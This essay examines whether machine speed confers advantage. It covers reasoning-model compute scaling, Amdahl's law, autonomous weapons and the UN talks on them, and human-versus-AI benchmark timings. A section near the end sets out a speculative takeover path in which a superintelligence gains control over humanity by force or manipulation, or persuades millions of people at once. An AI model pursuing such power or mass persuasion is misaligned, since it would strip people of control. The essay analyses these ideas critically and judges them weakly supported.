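Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, provide a partial test. Users can have the same model do more or less computation on a problem, and researchers call this computation test-time compute. Under a deadline, thinking ten times faster is equivalent to having ten times as long to think, so results from longer reasoning suggest how much speed would help.

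OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that its first reasoning model, o1, solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition for school students when given one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and having a scoring program choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. OpenAI also found that accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in test-time compute.

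A straight line on that kind of chart means that each equal gain takes several times as much computation as the one before. In December 2024 a later OpenAI model, o3, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. With 172 times as much computation it scored 87.5%, a gain of about five points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, fifteen more points would take a thousand times as much computation.

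The gains from more thinking also have limits. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, made a model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it reached the end of its working. Its score on the same competition rose from 50% to 57% and then levelled off, and adding the word more times could make the model repeat itself in loops. Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let a model try repeatedly to repair faults in real software. It repaired 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250, provided automatic tests could identify a successful repair. A fast thinker can produce many guesses, but someone still has to identify the right one. On problems without an automatic check, choosing the most popular answer stopped helping after a few hundred attempts.

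Longer reasoning made models less accurate on some problems. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) asked models how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and added an irrelevant remark about the probability that the apple was of a certain variety. Some models made more mistakes the longer they reasoned, because they tried to use the remark. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple gave models puzzles such as river crossings and the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of discs between pegs. Past a certain number of discs the models failed completely, and as they approached that point they wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Critics replied that the longest solutions didn't fit within the models' output limits and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, which makes the puzzle results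 weaker evidence than those of Gema and colleagues.

These were models of 2024 and 2025, and their successors may not fail on the same problems. The results still fit Hutter's view that extra computing power helps only as far as the program can use it. On problems within a program's range, though, more thinking time can make up for some lack of ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an experiment in which a program playing a simple board game could match one with ten times the training by doing about fifteen times as much computation during the game.

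### The parts that don't speed up

Suppose that thinking does get faster, and that faster thinking is useful. The emulated chemist still has to wait for her reactions to finish. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with several processors, gives the effect on the whole project. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

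speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If 60% of a project is thinking and thinking becomes 100 times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.5, times faster. A ten-year project would then take about four years, nearly all of it spent waiting.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
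| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Past a certain point, thinking faster helps very little. A machine that thinks a million times faster than the chemist is hardly better for her work than one that thinks a hundred times faster. The same is true for Solomonoff's chip designers if a new factory takes two years to build.

Institutions also cause delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The American regulator met to consider emergency approval almost a month after the final trial's results were announced. The rules require at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, which may partly explain the delay, and greater intelligence in the laboratory would not have shortened that notice period.

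But Amdahl's law assumes that the other 40% of the work stays the same, and a better thinker might change it. She could replace some experiments with simulations, get more out of old data, or work out in advance which experiments aren't worth doing. If that halved the time spent on experiments, the speed-up would be 4.9 instead of 2.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much of this, since if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing one.

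### More researchers as well as faster ones

One contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* objected to Vinge by pointing out that human progress accelerated over a long period in which brains didn't get faster. This suggests that speed is not the main source of progress, but it does little to reduce worries about machines, because they can also become more numerous and share knowledge.

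MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case mainly on how many copies of AI models could run at once. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold each year, while the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together these trends would allow 25 times as many copies each year. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, so once AI systems collectively match human researchers, total research effort would start to grow hundreds of times faster than it does now.

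More researchers don't produce proportionately more research, because they duplicate one another's work and make the easiest discoveries first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both. They assume that a hundred times as many researchers would speed up progress only about thirtyfold (100 to the power of 0.75), and they calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take about 600 times the present research effort by the decade's end. They raise this to 10,000 times to leave a margin for equipment and experiments. Even in their cautious scenario, effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, so they consider a century's progress in ten years more likely than not.

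Amdahl's law only partly applies to this reply, because it concerns how long a single project takes. A hundred chemists can't make a reaction finish sooner, but with a hundred laboratories they can finish a hundred projects in the time of one. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that firms would have a strong incentive to build the laboratories, and that mathematics and computer science need few of them. Fast progress in those subjects could raise the average rate of progress even if medicine stood still, although a higher average would not help patients waiting for a drug.

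The disagreement is about how far thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratories. The formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse use to allow for physical limits gives thinking a weight of 70%. With the same equipment, a hundred times as much thinking then produces about 25 times as much research, and there is no ceiling. Under Amdahl's law, if thinking is 70% of the work, speeding it up can make research at most 3.3 times as fast. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less favourable assumption, that as researchers multiply, more of the remaining work consists of experiments that must be done one after another. The ten-million-fold increase then makes technology advance about 13 times as fast as now, before allowing for discoveries getting harder, and they admit that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear".

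More thinkers can't always make up for lower-quality thinking either. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against "the World", in which four strong players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to argue that their estimate is too low, because developers could spend some of the extra computing power on cleverer models instead of more copies. If so, their forecast depends on the quality of the models' thinking, and Walsh's doubts about how easily machines can improve that quality apply again.

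Slow institutions hold research back, but they don't necessarily make people safer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if technology advanced ten times faster while people carried on at their usual pace, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they'd needed to decide within 24 hours.

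## Reaction speed and the replacement of soldiers: 2009 to 2026

Machines might replace soldiers simply because they react faster, and military writers have argued since 2009 about whether this will happen. A gunner on a warship has little time to stop an incoming missile, so speed matters much more to him than to a chemist who has to wait for a reaction to finish.

### Human reaction time

People take about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on. In that time the eye must turn light into nerve signals, the signals must cross the brain and travel down the arm, and the muscles must contract. Training shortens the delay only slightly. A sprinter who moves within a tenth of a second of the gun is charged with a false start, on the assumption that nobody can react that quickly.

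The delay grows with the number of possible signals. The British psychologist W. E. Hick (1952), in *On the Rate of Gain of Information*, had people watch up to ten lamps and press a different key for each. Their reaction times roughly fitted a formula now known as Hick's law:

*T* = *b* log₂(*n* + 1).

Here *T* is the reaction time, *n* is the number of equally likely signals, and *b* is a constant for the person and the task. The formula adds 1 to *n* because the person also has to judge whether any lamp has come on. If *b* is 0.2 seconds, a reaction takes 0.2 seconds with one lamp, 0.4 with three, 0.6 with seven and 0.8 with fifteen. That is five bits a second, not far from Zheng and Meister's figure of ten.

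Hick's law holds best when the link between signal and response is arbitrary. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Leonard made keys vibrate under people's fingertips and asked them to press whichever key moved. Adding keys hardly slowed them down. A pilot swerving to avoid a collision probably reacts more like Leonard's subjects than Hick's.

Both experiments also used signals that nobody could mistake. A radar operator has to work out whether the dot on his screen is a bomber or an airliner before he presses a key, and that can take far longer than a fifth of a second.

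### Boyd's loop

Military planners' interest in speed owes much to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who served in the Korean War. He described combat as a loop of four steps: observe, orient (make sense of what you see), decide and act. Each action changes the situation, so the loop starts again. If one pilot completes the loop in three seconds and his opponent takes five, the faster pilot has already changed the situation by the time the slower one acts, so the slower pilot is responding to circumstances that no longer exist.

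Hudson Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Future Warfare* traces the idea to the fights between American F-86s and Soviet-made MiG-15s. The MiG climbed and turned better and had more powerful guns, yet the Americans shot down 3.7 aircraft for each one they lost. The article attributes this to the F-86's radar and the better view from its cockpit, which let pilots size up the situation sooner. The ratio is weak evidence for the theory, because many of the American pilots were also better trained and had fought in the Second World War. The better view also has little to do with quick reflexes, since its advantage is in observing.

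Later planners applied the idea to whole armies. In 1998 Arthur Cebrowski of the US Navy proposed connecting every unit and sensor in one network, much as Wal-Mart connected its tills to its suppliers. The American military tried this in Afghanistan and Iraq. According to the Hudson Institute, American command centres in Kuwait and Qatar received more reports than they could process, many of them duplicate or contradictory. Faster observation had moved the delay to the next step, orientation. The Pentagon now hopes AI will shorten that step too, by sorting the data and proposing plans for a commander to approve.

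### Twenty-nine seconds

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying towards it at 850 metres a second. The crew have

25,000 ÷ 850 ≈ 29 seconds.

The missile travels 170 metres in the fifth of a second a person takes to react. That is less than 1% of its flight, so perfect reflexes would hardly help. The crew need most of their time to identify the object, check that it isn't a friendly aircraft and get permission to fire.

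Their own missile also needs time to get there. If it averages 1,000 metres a second, the two missiles approach each other at 1,850 metres a second, and the delay before firing has these effects:

| Delay before firing | Distance at which the missiles meet | Time left if the shot misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 13.1 km | 15 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 8.9 km | 10 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 4.3 km | 5 seconds |

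A crew that takes twenty seconds to respond has time for only one shot. If six missiles arrive together and one officer spends five seconds on each, one will hit the ship while he is still considering it. A computer can assess all six at once.

Navies accepted this long ago. Once in automatic mode, the Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can find, track and fire at incoming missiles without a further order. As with a fuse, people make the judgement in advance, when an officer decides whether the ship is in enough danger to switch that mode on.

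Keeping a person in charge of each shot doesn't help much if that person has no time to think. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery's computer wrongly classified a US Navy F/A-18 as an enemy. Its operators had a few seconds, which in Wiener's terms was enough time to notice and to act but not to understand. They fired, as the computer indicated, and killed the pilot.

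More time helps people judge a threat correctly, but doesn't guarantee that they will. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* had several minutes to identify Iran Air Flight 655 before they shot it down and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. In 1983 a Soviet officer had a few minutes to consider a warning of American nuclear missiles, and rightly judged it a false alarm. The warning system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles. The Hudson Institute fears that if machines made such decisions, two countries could fall into a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can stop it, much as the two booksellers' programs described by Bishop drove up a price.

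### Machines against players and pilots

Several contests since 2019 have pitted machines against experts at tasks where quick reactions count.

StarCraft II is a computer game in which two players build armies and fight in real time, and neither can see the whole map. In January 2019 the AI laboratory DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, each by five games to nil. DeepMind said speed wasn't the reason, because AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with Komincz's 390, and took about 350 milliseconds to react.

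Players objected that AlphaStar's average action rate was misleading. In battle the rate rose above 1,000 actions a minute, and nearly every click was useful, whereas professionals make many unnecessary clicks. AlphaStar could also take in everything visible on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. A new version that had to move the camera lost a live game to Komincz. That version had trained for only a short time, so the loss doesn't show how much the wider view had mattered.

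DeepMind then accepted tighter limits. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Vinyals and colleagues (2019) described a version that used the in-game camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously online and ranked above 99.8% of players. Most of its skill therefore didn't depend on superhuman speed, though the ranking doesn't show that it could beat the champion.

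The AlphaDogfight trials, held in August 2020 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, came closer to war. Programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against one another, using only guns. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulator gave the program the exact position and motion of both aircraft, while the pilot had to keep track of his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. The program also often flew straight at him and fired as they closed. Air Force training rules forbid this because pilots might collide, a danger that did not exist in the simulator.

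*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) reports real-world races between Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, and three champion pilots, who steered their own drones by watching video from an onboard camera. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, and the pilots took about 220. A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 3.6 metres in the time between. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and flew the fastest lap.

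Each side had some advantages. Swift had motion sensors on board, whereas the pilots, standing on the ground, couldn't feel their drones move. But the pilots' cameras sent 120 pictures a second and Swift's only 30. Swift had trained on the course in simulation, and the pilots had a week to practise on the real one. Swift lost ten races, or two in five, although it could react more than five times as fast as the pilots. Eight of those losses came from hitting a gate or the other drone.

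AI programs have since flown real fighters. Between December 2022 and September 2023 they flew an adapted F-16, the X-62A, 21 times. In September 2023 it fought mock dogfights with a piloted F-16, though DARPA didn't say who won. DARPA said that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour, and that the safety pilots on board never had to take over. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, a program by the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E in practice fights at long range, where reading the radar matters more than reflexes. Centaur told the pilot when to fire but did not fire itself.

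Drone races between people and AI have remained close. In April 2025 an AI drone from Delft University of Technology, using a single camera, won a championship in Abu Dhabi and then beat three former champions of the Drone Racing League. At the next championship, in January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim narrowly beat an AI drone.

| Contest | Result for the machine | What the machine didn't have to do |
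|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | Won 10–0, then lost one game | Move a camera, or keep to a human rate of clicking in battle |
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Won 5–0 | Find or identify its opponent, or fear a collision |
| Swift, 2023 | Won 15–10 | Fly a course it had never practised |
| X-62A, 2023 | Not published | Decide whether an aircraft was hostile |
| Abu Dhabi drone races, 2025 and 2026 | Won, then narrowly lost | Find targets or avoid bystanders |

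In every one of these contests the organisers had already settled who or what the opponent was, so the machines never had to tell an opponent from a civilian. The Patriot's operators and the crew of the *Vincennes* went wrong in identifying their targets. The results are good evidence that machines can out-fly people once the identification is done, but little evidence of how well machines would identify targets themselves.

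### The argument for replacing soldiers

The American defence analyst P. W. Singer made the best-known case that robots would change who fights in *Wired for War* (2009). Put briefly, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Robots can do work that is dull, dirty or dangerous, and no family grieves when one is destroyed.
2. At first a person steers each robot by remote control. But this saves few people, and the enemy can jam the radio link.
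3. So armies let robots do more by themselves, one exception at a time. A robot that loses contact may drive itself home, and later it may shoot back at whoever attacks it.
4. Eventually the robots act too fast for anyone to follow. The operator can still veto a shot, but he has perhaps half a second to do so and seldom thinks he knows better than the machine.

*The Coming of 'Killer Robots'* (Coker, 2013) quotes Gordon Johnson, who worked on robots for the American military, making the first step of the argument more bluntly: "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." Johnson expected people to keep planning and directing wars while machines did more of the fighting. Hudson Institute adds that an uncrewed aircraft can be smaller and cheaper, and can make turns too sharp for a human body to withstand. It also claims that a remote-controlled weapon can't compete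 with an autonomous one because its operator decides too slowly.

Step 3 can happen even if robots are no better than soldiers at anything, as long as a radio link breaks and the commander prefers a clumsy robot to a useless one. The commander also has to consider what the enemy's robots will do. This competitive pressure, which also exists outside war, makes each exception harder to refuse.

Forecasts of how soon this would happen have a poor record. Coker cites an American study that predicted that robots would be running and walking on the battlefield by 2020, and another, from 2003, that predicted that autonomous robots would be fully networked there by about 2025. Robots did arrive in Iraq in large numbers. Hudson Institute says that American forces had 150 unmanned weapons in 2004 and 12,000 in 2008, while Coker counts 5,000 robots within five years of the invasion. But people controlled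 these machines remotely, and many of them were bomb-disposal robots, which let technicians stand further from the bomb but didn't replace them.

### Cheap prediction and human judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay draw nearly the opposite conclusion about people's importance. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether the shape under a camouflage net is a tank. Judgement means deciding what matters, for example how many civilian lives it would be worth losing to destroy that tank. They regard today's AI as a way of making prediction easy.

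Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI will make human judgement more important in war. When something becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever is used with it. If the price of coffee falls, cafés need more milk. Similarly, an army that can identify a thousand possible targets a day instead of ten has a hundred times as many decisions to make about whether to attack.

They don't claim that every military job needs a person. How far an army can automate a task depends on whether it has good data and whether it can state in advance what it wants:

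| | Aims easy to state in advance | Aims hard to state |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Automate the task | Let the machine predict and a person decide |
| **Poor data** | Armies may automate too soon | Leave it to people |

The ship in the 29-second case can belong in the top left-hand box. Far out at sea, with no airliners about, almost anything approaching at 850 metres a second is a missile, and the crew certainly want to stop it. A patrol looking for insurgents in a town belongs at the bottom right. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to feed the machines false data or create situations their designers didn't foresee, so wars with AI may be long and confused instead of quick.

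This is a good answer to the claim that better prediction makes commanders unnecessary. It is a weaker answer to the claim that ordinary soldiers will be replaced, because judgement can become more valuable while fewer people exercise it. If one officer writes the rules for a thousand armed drones, his judgement matters more than before, but the drones have still replaced a thousand infantrymen.

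It also assumes that judgement will remain a human skill. Gerras and Hill, who teach at the US Army War College, argue in *Meat Versus Machines* that armies shouldn't count on this. They focus on intuition, the quick judgement that experts can't fully explain. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters recognise a fire as similar to one they have seen before and usually choose a good plan at once. But the psychologist Paul Meehl found that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes at least as well as clinical experts did. Daniel Kahneman explained the difference. He said intuition becomes reliable only where events follow regular patterns and people get plenty of practice and prompt feedback. Gerras and Hill point out that war seldom provides any of these, and that a machine can learn from bad mistakes that an officer might not survive.

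Like a human expert, a machine that learns needs regular patterns and feedback. It could fight a million simulated wars, but it would learn whatever the simulation's designers believed about war, which was Wiener's worry about war games. The evidence against experts' intuition is a reason to distrust confident judgments from both generals and software.

Meehl's result also does not cover judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. A formula can beat a doctor at predicting which patients will recover because the outcomes can be checked, but there is no comparable way to check how many soldiers a country ought to risk for a hill. A machine might learn to predict its commander's choices, which could be enough for routine decisions. Language models can also discuss the reasons for a choice, but they are often too slow to do so while a missile is approaching.

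### Robots and drones in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use robots on a large scale and have given them some autonomy. Ground robots mostly carry ammunition and food to the front, bring back the wounded and lay mines, with an operator steering from a shelter. Some also fight. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade reported attacking Russian positions north of Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. Another Ukrainian unit said that in 2025 a robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days with no soldiers beside it. People serviced and reloaded it every two days, and an operator controlled it remotely and decided when to fire.

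Jamming has done more than the need for fast reactions to encourage autonomy in aerial drones. Hudson Institute reports that Ukraine's remote-controlled Bayraktar drones did well early in the war until Russian units learned to jam them. One remedy is a long fibre-optic cable that keeps the pilot in control, and another is software that takes over near the end of the flight. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), describes Ukrainian drones that can chase a person or tank that a human operator has chosen, even if jamming cuts the link.

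In August 2026 The New York Times reported that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three civilians in Ukraine that summer. Sparrow, who wants a ban on such weapons, doubted that the drone was fully autonomous, because somebody had decided to attack gas cylinders and fired it towards a particular filling station, where it recognised the propane tanks and crashed into them. He also saw little new in the capability, since Israel's Harpy drone circles until somebody switches on an air-defence radar and then dives into it, and an American anti-ship missile can pick the most valuable ship in a group.

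Whether these count as autonomous weapons depends on what "selecting a target" means. The Russian drone and the Harpy both qualify if it means picking out the particular object to hit, but not if it means deciding what kind of thing to attack and where, because people still did that. Sparrow notes that even some anti-tank mines can tell a tank from a tractor, and few people worry about those. On either definition, the machine did not exercise the kind of judgment Goldfarb and Lindsay have in mind. If nobody considered who might be at the filling station, that judgment is what failed.

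Autonomous attacks still seem unusual. In the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, carried by WFTV, activists said that drones had struck targets independently in a few conflicts but that no army had yet adopted them widely. David Petraeus, a retired American general and former head of the CIA, expects wider use. According to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026), he predicts that Ukraine will see more autonomous systems by the end of 2026 and that AI will begin to direct whole networks of sensors and weapons by 2030. He also expects "AI staff officers" that never sleep. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads American forces in the Middle East, says in the same article that people will always decide what to shoot and when. Both can be right if a person approves a list of targets that software has drawn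 up, as the Patriot's operators did.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement. In September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed on a text after talks led by the Netherlands. The next month, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, as Stop Killer Robots announced in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

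The convention's review conference in Geneva then had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, but it ended early on 21 November without a mandate to do so. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

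Most countries wanted more. About 100 supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine, which has an obvious use for autonomous weapons, was among the countries that supported a treaty or were willing to accept one.

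Opponents of a ban can appeal to Boyd. Hudson Institute argues that if the faster side wins, rules that slow weapons down will "only tie the hands of good people" while others ignore them. This is a serious objection to a complete ban, but the Red Cross wants to prohibit only autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Those rules could still allow a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea. The speed argument is strongest for that kind of weapon, and much weaker for a drone that hunts for people in a town, where the hard part is identifying the target and a mistake can't be undone.

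### From the soldier to the species

Some writers expect that replacing soldiers will lead to replacing, or at least subjugating, everybody. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023), the military theorist Ben Zweibelson describes this as a change in people's position relative to the "loop" of decision and action. A person *in* the loop approves each attack. One *on* the loop supervises, and can interrupt, a machine that attacks by itself. One *behind* the loop can't keep up, and finds out afterwards what the machine did. Eventually all of humanity may be *under* the loop, with some superior intelligence making every important decision. The essay's title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound to advanced AI like the slow songs of whales.

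Speed could explain the first three positions. A crew that approves each shot against one missile may only be able to supervise the response to six, and against a large swarm of drones it may be able only to read the log. Zweibelson expects people to keep making most decisions in war for another decade or two, because no narrow AI can handle the variety of situations involved.

The last position requires much more than speed. Zweibelson suggests two ways to reach it. One is an AI that surpasses people at everything and becomes what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority over all of civilisation. The other is a group of people who have enhanced themselves so much that they are no longer recognisably human. He tentatively places this stage between 2075 and 2100, and stresses that it is hypothetical.

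A missile-defence system that decides in a tenth of a second has no control over taxes, treaties or whether the country goes to war. To rule humanity, a machine would have to be competent at governing as well as fighting, and people would have to give it power or be unable to stop it from taking power. It would also have to keep that power everywhere, which, as Zweibelson points out, no person or group has ever done. He suggests that a superintelligence might win control by reason, force or manipulation, but this depends on his assumption that it outdoes people in every conceivable way. The history of faster and faster weapons adds little to his argument.

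Zweibelson's own example of the fall of Kabul in 2021 is evidence that speed isn't always decisive, even in war. The Taliban spent years persuading members of the Afghan security forces not to resist, by phone, by text and in person. The army, which the United States had equipped and trained, collapsed faster than Western advisers had thought possible. Zweibelson asks what would happen if an AI could hold such conversations with millions of people at once. Such an AI could threaten a government without firing a shot, even if it took as long as a person to think of each reply.

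## People and AI models reasoning against the clock: 2019 to 2026

A language model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, since a token is about three quarters of a word. People speak at around 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second, so the model produces words about 30 times as fast. But a reasoning model may write a lot before it answers. If a puzzle takes 50,000 tokens, the model needs more than eight minutes at 100 tokens a second, so a person who solves it in three minutes is faster.

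In general,

time to solution = tokens written ÷ tokens per second + time spent waiting for tools,

where the tools are things like programs the model runs and web pages it fetches. To tie with the person, the model would have to solve the puzzle in 18,000 tokens, or write about 280 tokens a second. Developers work on both numbers. When OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called them "very token-efficient" and recommended an "ultrafast" version of one of them, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Whether people reason faster than machines therefore depends on the problem and the model.

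### Chollet's case for measuring learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several weights, his measure for a single task is roughly

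difficulty of the new situations it can handle ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience).

Suppose two apprentices can fit a lock to any door, one after learning on 20 doors and the other after 2,000. They are equally skilled, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

Chollet's measure counts experience rather than hours. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in nine hours by playing about 44 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero therefore learned chess in far less time than Kasparov did, but far less efficiently by Chollet's measure.

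Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is the set of coloured-grid puzzles that OpenAI's o3 did well on in December 2024. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted.

People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported that o3 took 1.3 minutes per puzzle, or 13.8 minutes with the extra computation that raised its score. So at the end of 2024, people reasoned faster than o3 on these puzzles, even though o3 wrote text far faster than anyone can talk.

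Not everyone accepts that this is a test of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to learning efficiently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a test built from one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. This is a fair objection to treating an ARC score as a measure of general ability, but it matters less for a comparison of speed, which needs only a task that people and machines can both attempt.

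### Two hours and thirty-two hours

Performance on a 30-second puzzle is weak evidence of performance on a day-long job. *RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared people with AI agents on seven problems in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run as fast as possible. An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools and looking at the results. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Both sides could keep improving their solutions until time ran out, so the test measured how much they achieved in a given time.

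| Total time allowed | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agents |

The last row gives the best result from several attempts, for both experts and agents, so it doesn't describe people working for 32 hours at a stretch.

The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts did. That gave them a big lead at the start, while the experts were still reading the code. But the agents gained less from each additional hour, while the experts kept improving their solutions. This fits the objection that people reason better given time, but not the objection that they reason faster. The agents ran on models from 2024, so the hour at which people overtook them is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

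At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four, but took up to three days on some of them. A year later, a Gemini model solved five within the students' time limit, and the organisers confirmed its score. OpenAI announced the same result for its own model, whose answers were marked by former medallists. Neither model solved the sixth problem, though a few students did.

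Programming followed a similar course. In July 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak finished ahead of an OpenAI model, which came second, in a ten-hour contest in Tokyo to find the best solution to a single hard problem. In September, OpenAI said its models had solved all twelve problems of the world finals for university teams within the five hours allowed. The best human team solved eleven. The Tokyo contest was more like RE-Bench because it rewarded people who kept improving a solution that already worked, whereas each problem in the university finals had a right answer.

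### ARC-AGI-2

By 2025 models had become good enough at Chollet's original puzzles that the foundation replaced them with ARC-AGI-2. The new puzzles combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds. The best commercial models scored about 3% on them in May 2025 and more than 90% in 2026.

Part of that rise may come from practice. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the correct solutions. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence comes from a run of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet in its working it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses.

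This shows that the model had seen ARC puzzles before, but not how much that helped. Prior exposure matters a lot for Chollet's measure, which divides by experience, so training on a million such puzzles would greatly lower a model's score. It matters less to someone who just wants a quick answer, because a model that needed extensive training can still solve a puzzle quickly if it is of a familiar kind.

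### ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

The foundation designed its next test to make practice less useful. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the player gets a small video game without instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation deliberately made the private games used for official scores different from the public ones.

The test does not measure speed in seconds. The games are turn-based, so nothing moves until the player does. If people typically need *h* actions to complete a level and the machine needs *a*, its score for that level is

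(*h* ÷ *a*)²,

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. A machine that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. Time spent thinking costs nothing, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. A model that considers each move for ten minutes gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly.

A 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 showed that making moves quickly helps little. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), programs had eight hours to play three games and could make ten moves a second, enough for 96,000 moves in each game. The winning program, which learned which moves were likely to change something on the screen, scored 12.58%. More than 1,200 people also played the games, and they won most of them, according to *The ARC of Progress towards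 AGI* (2026).

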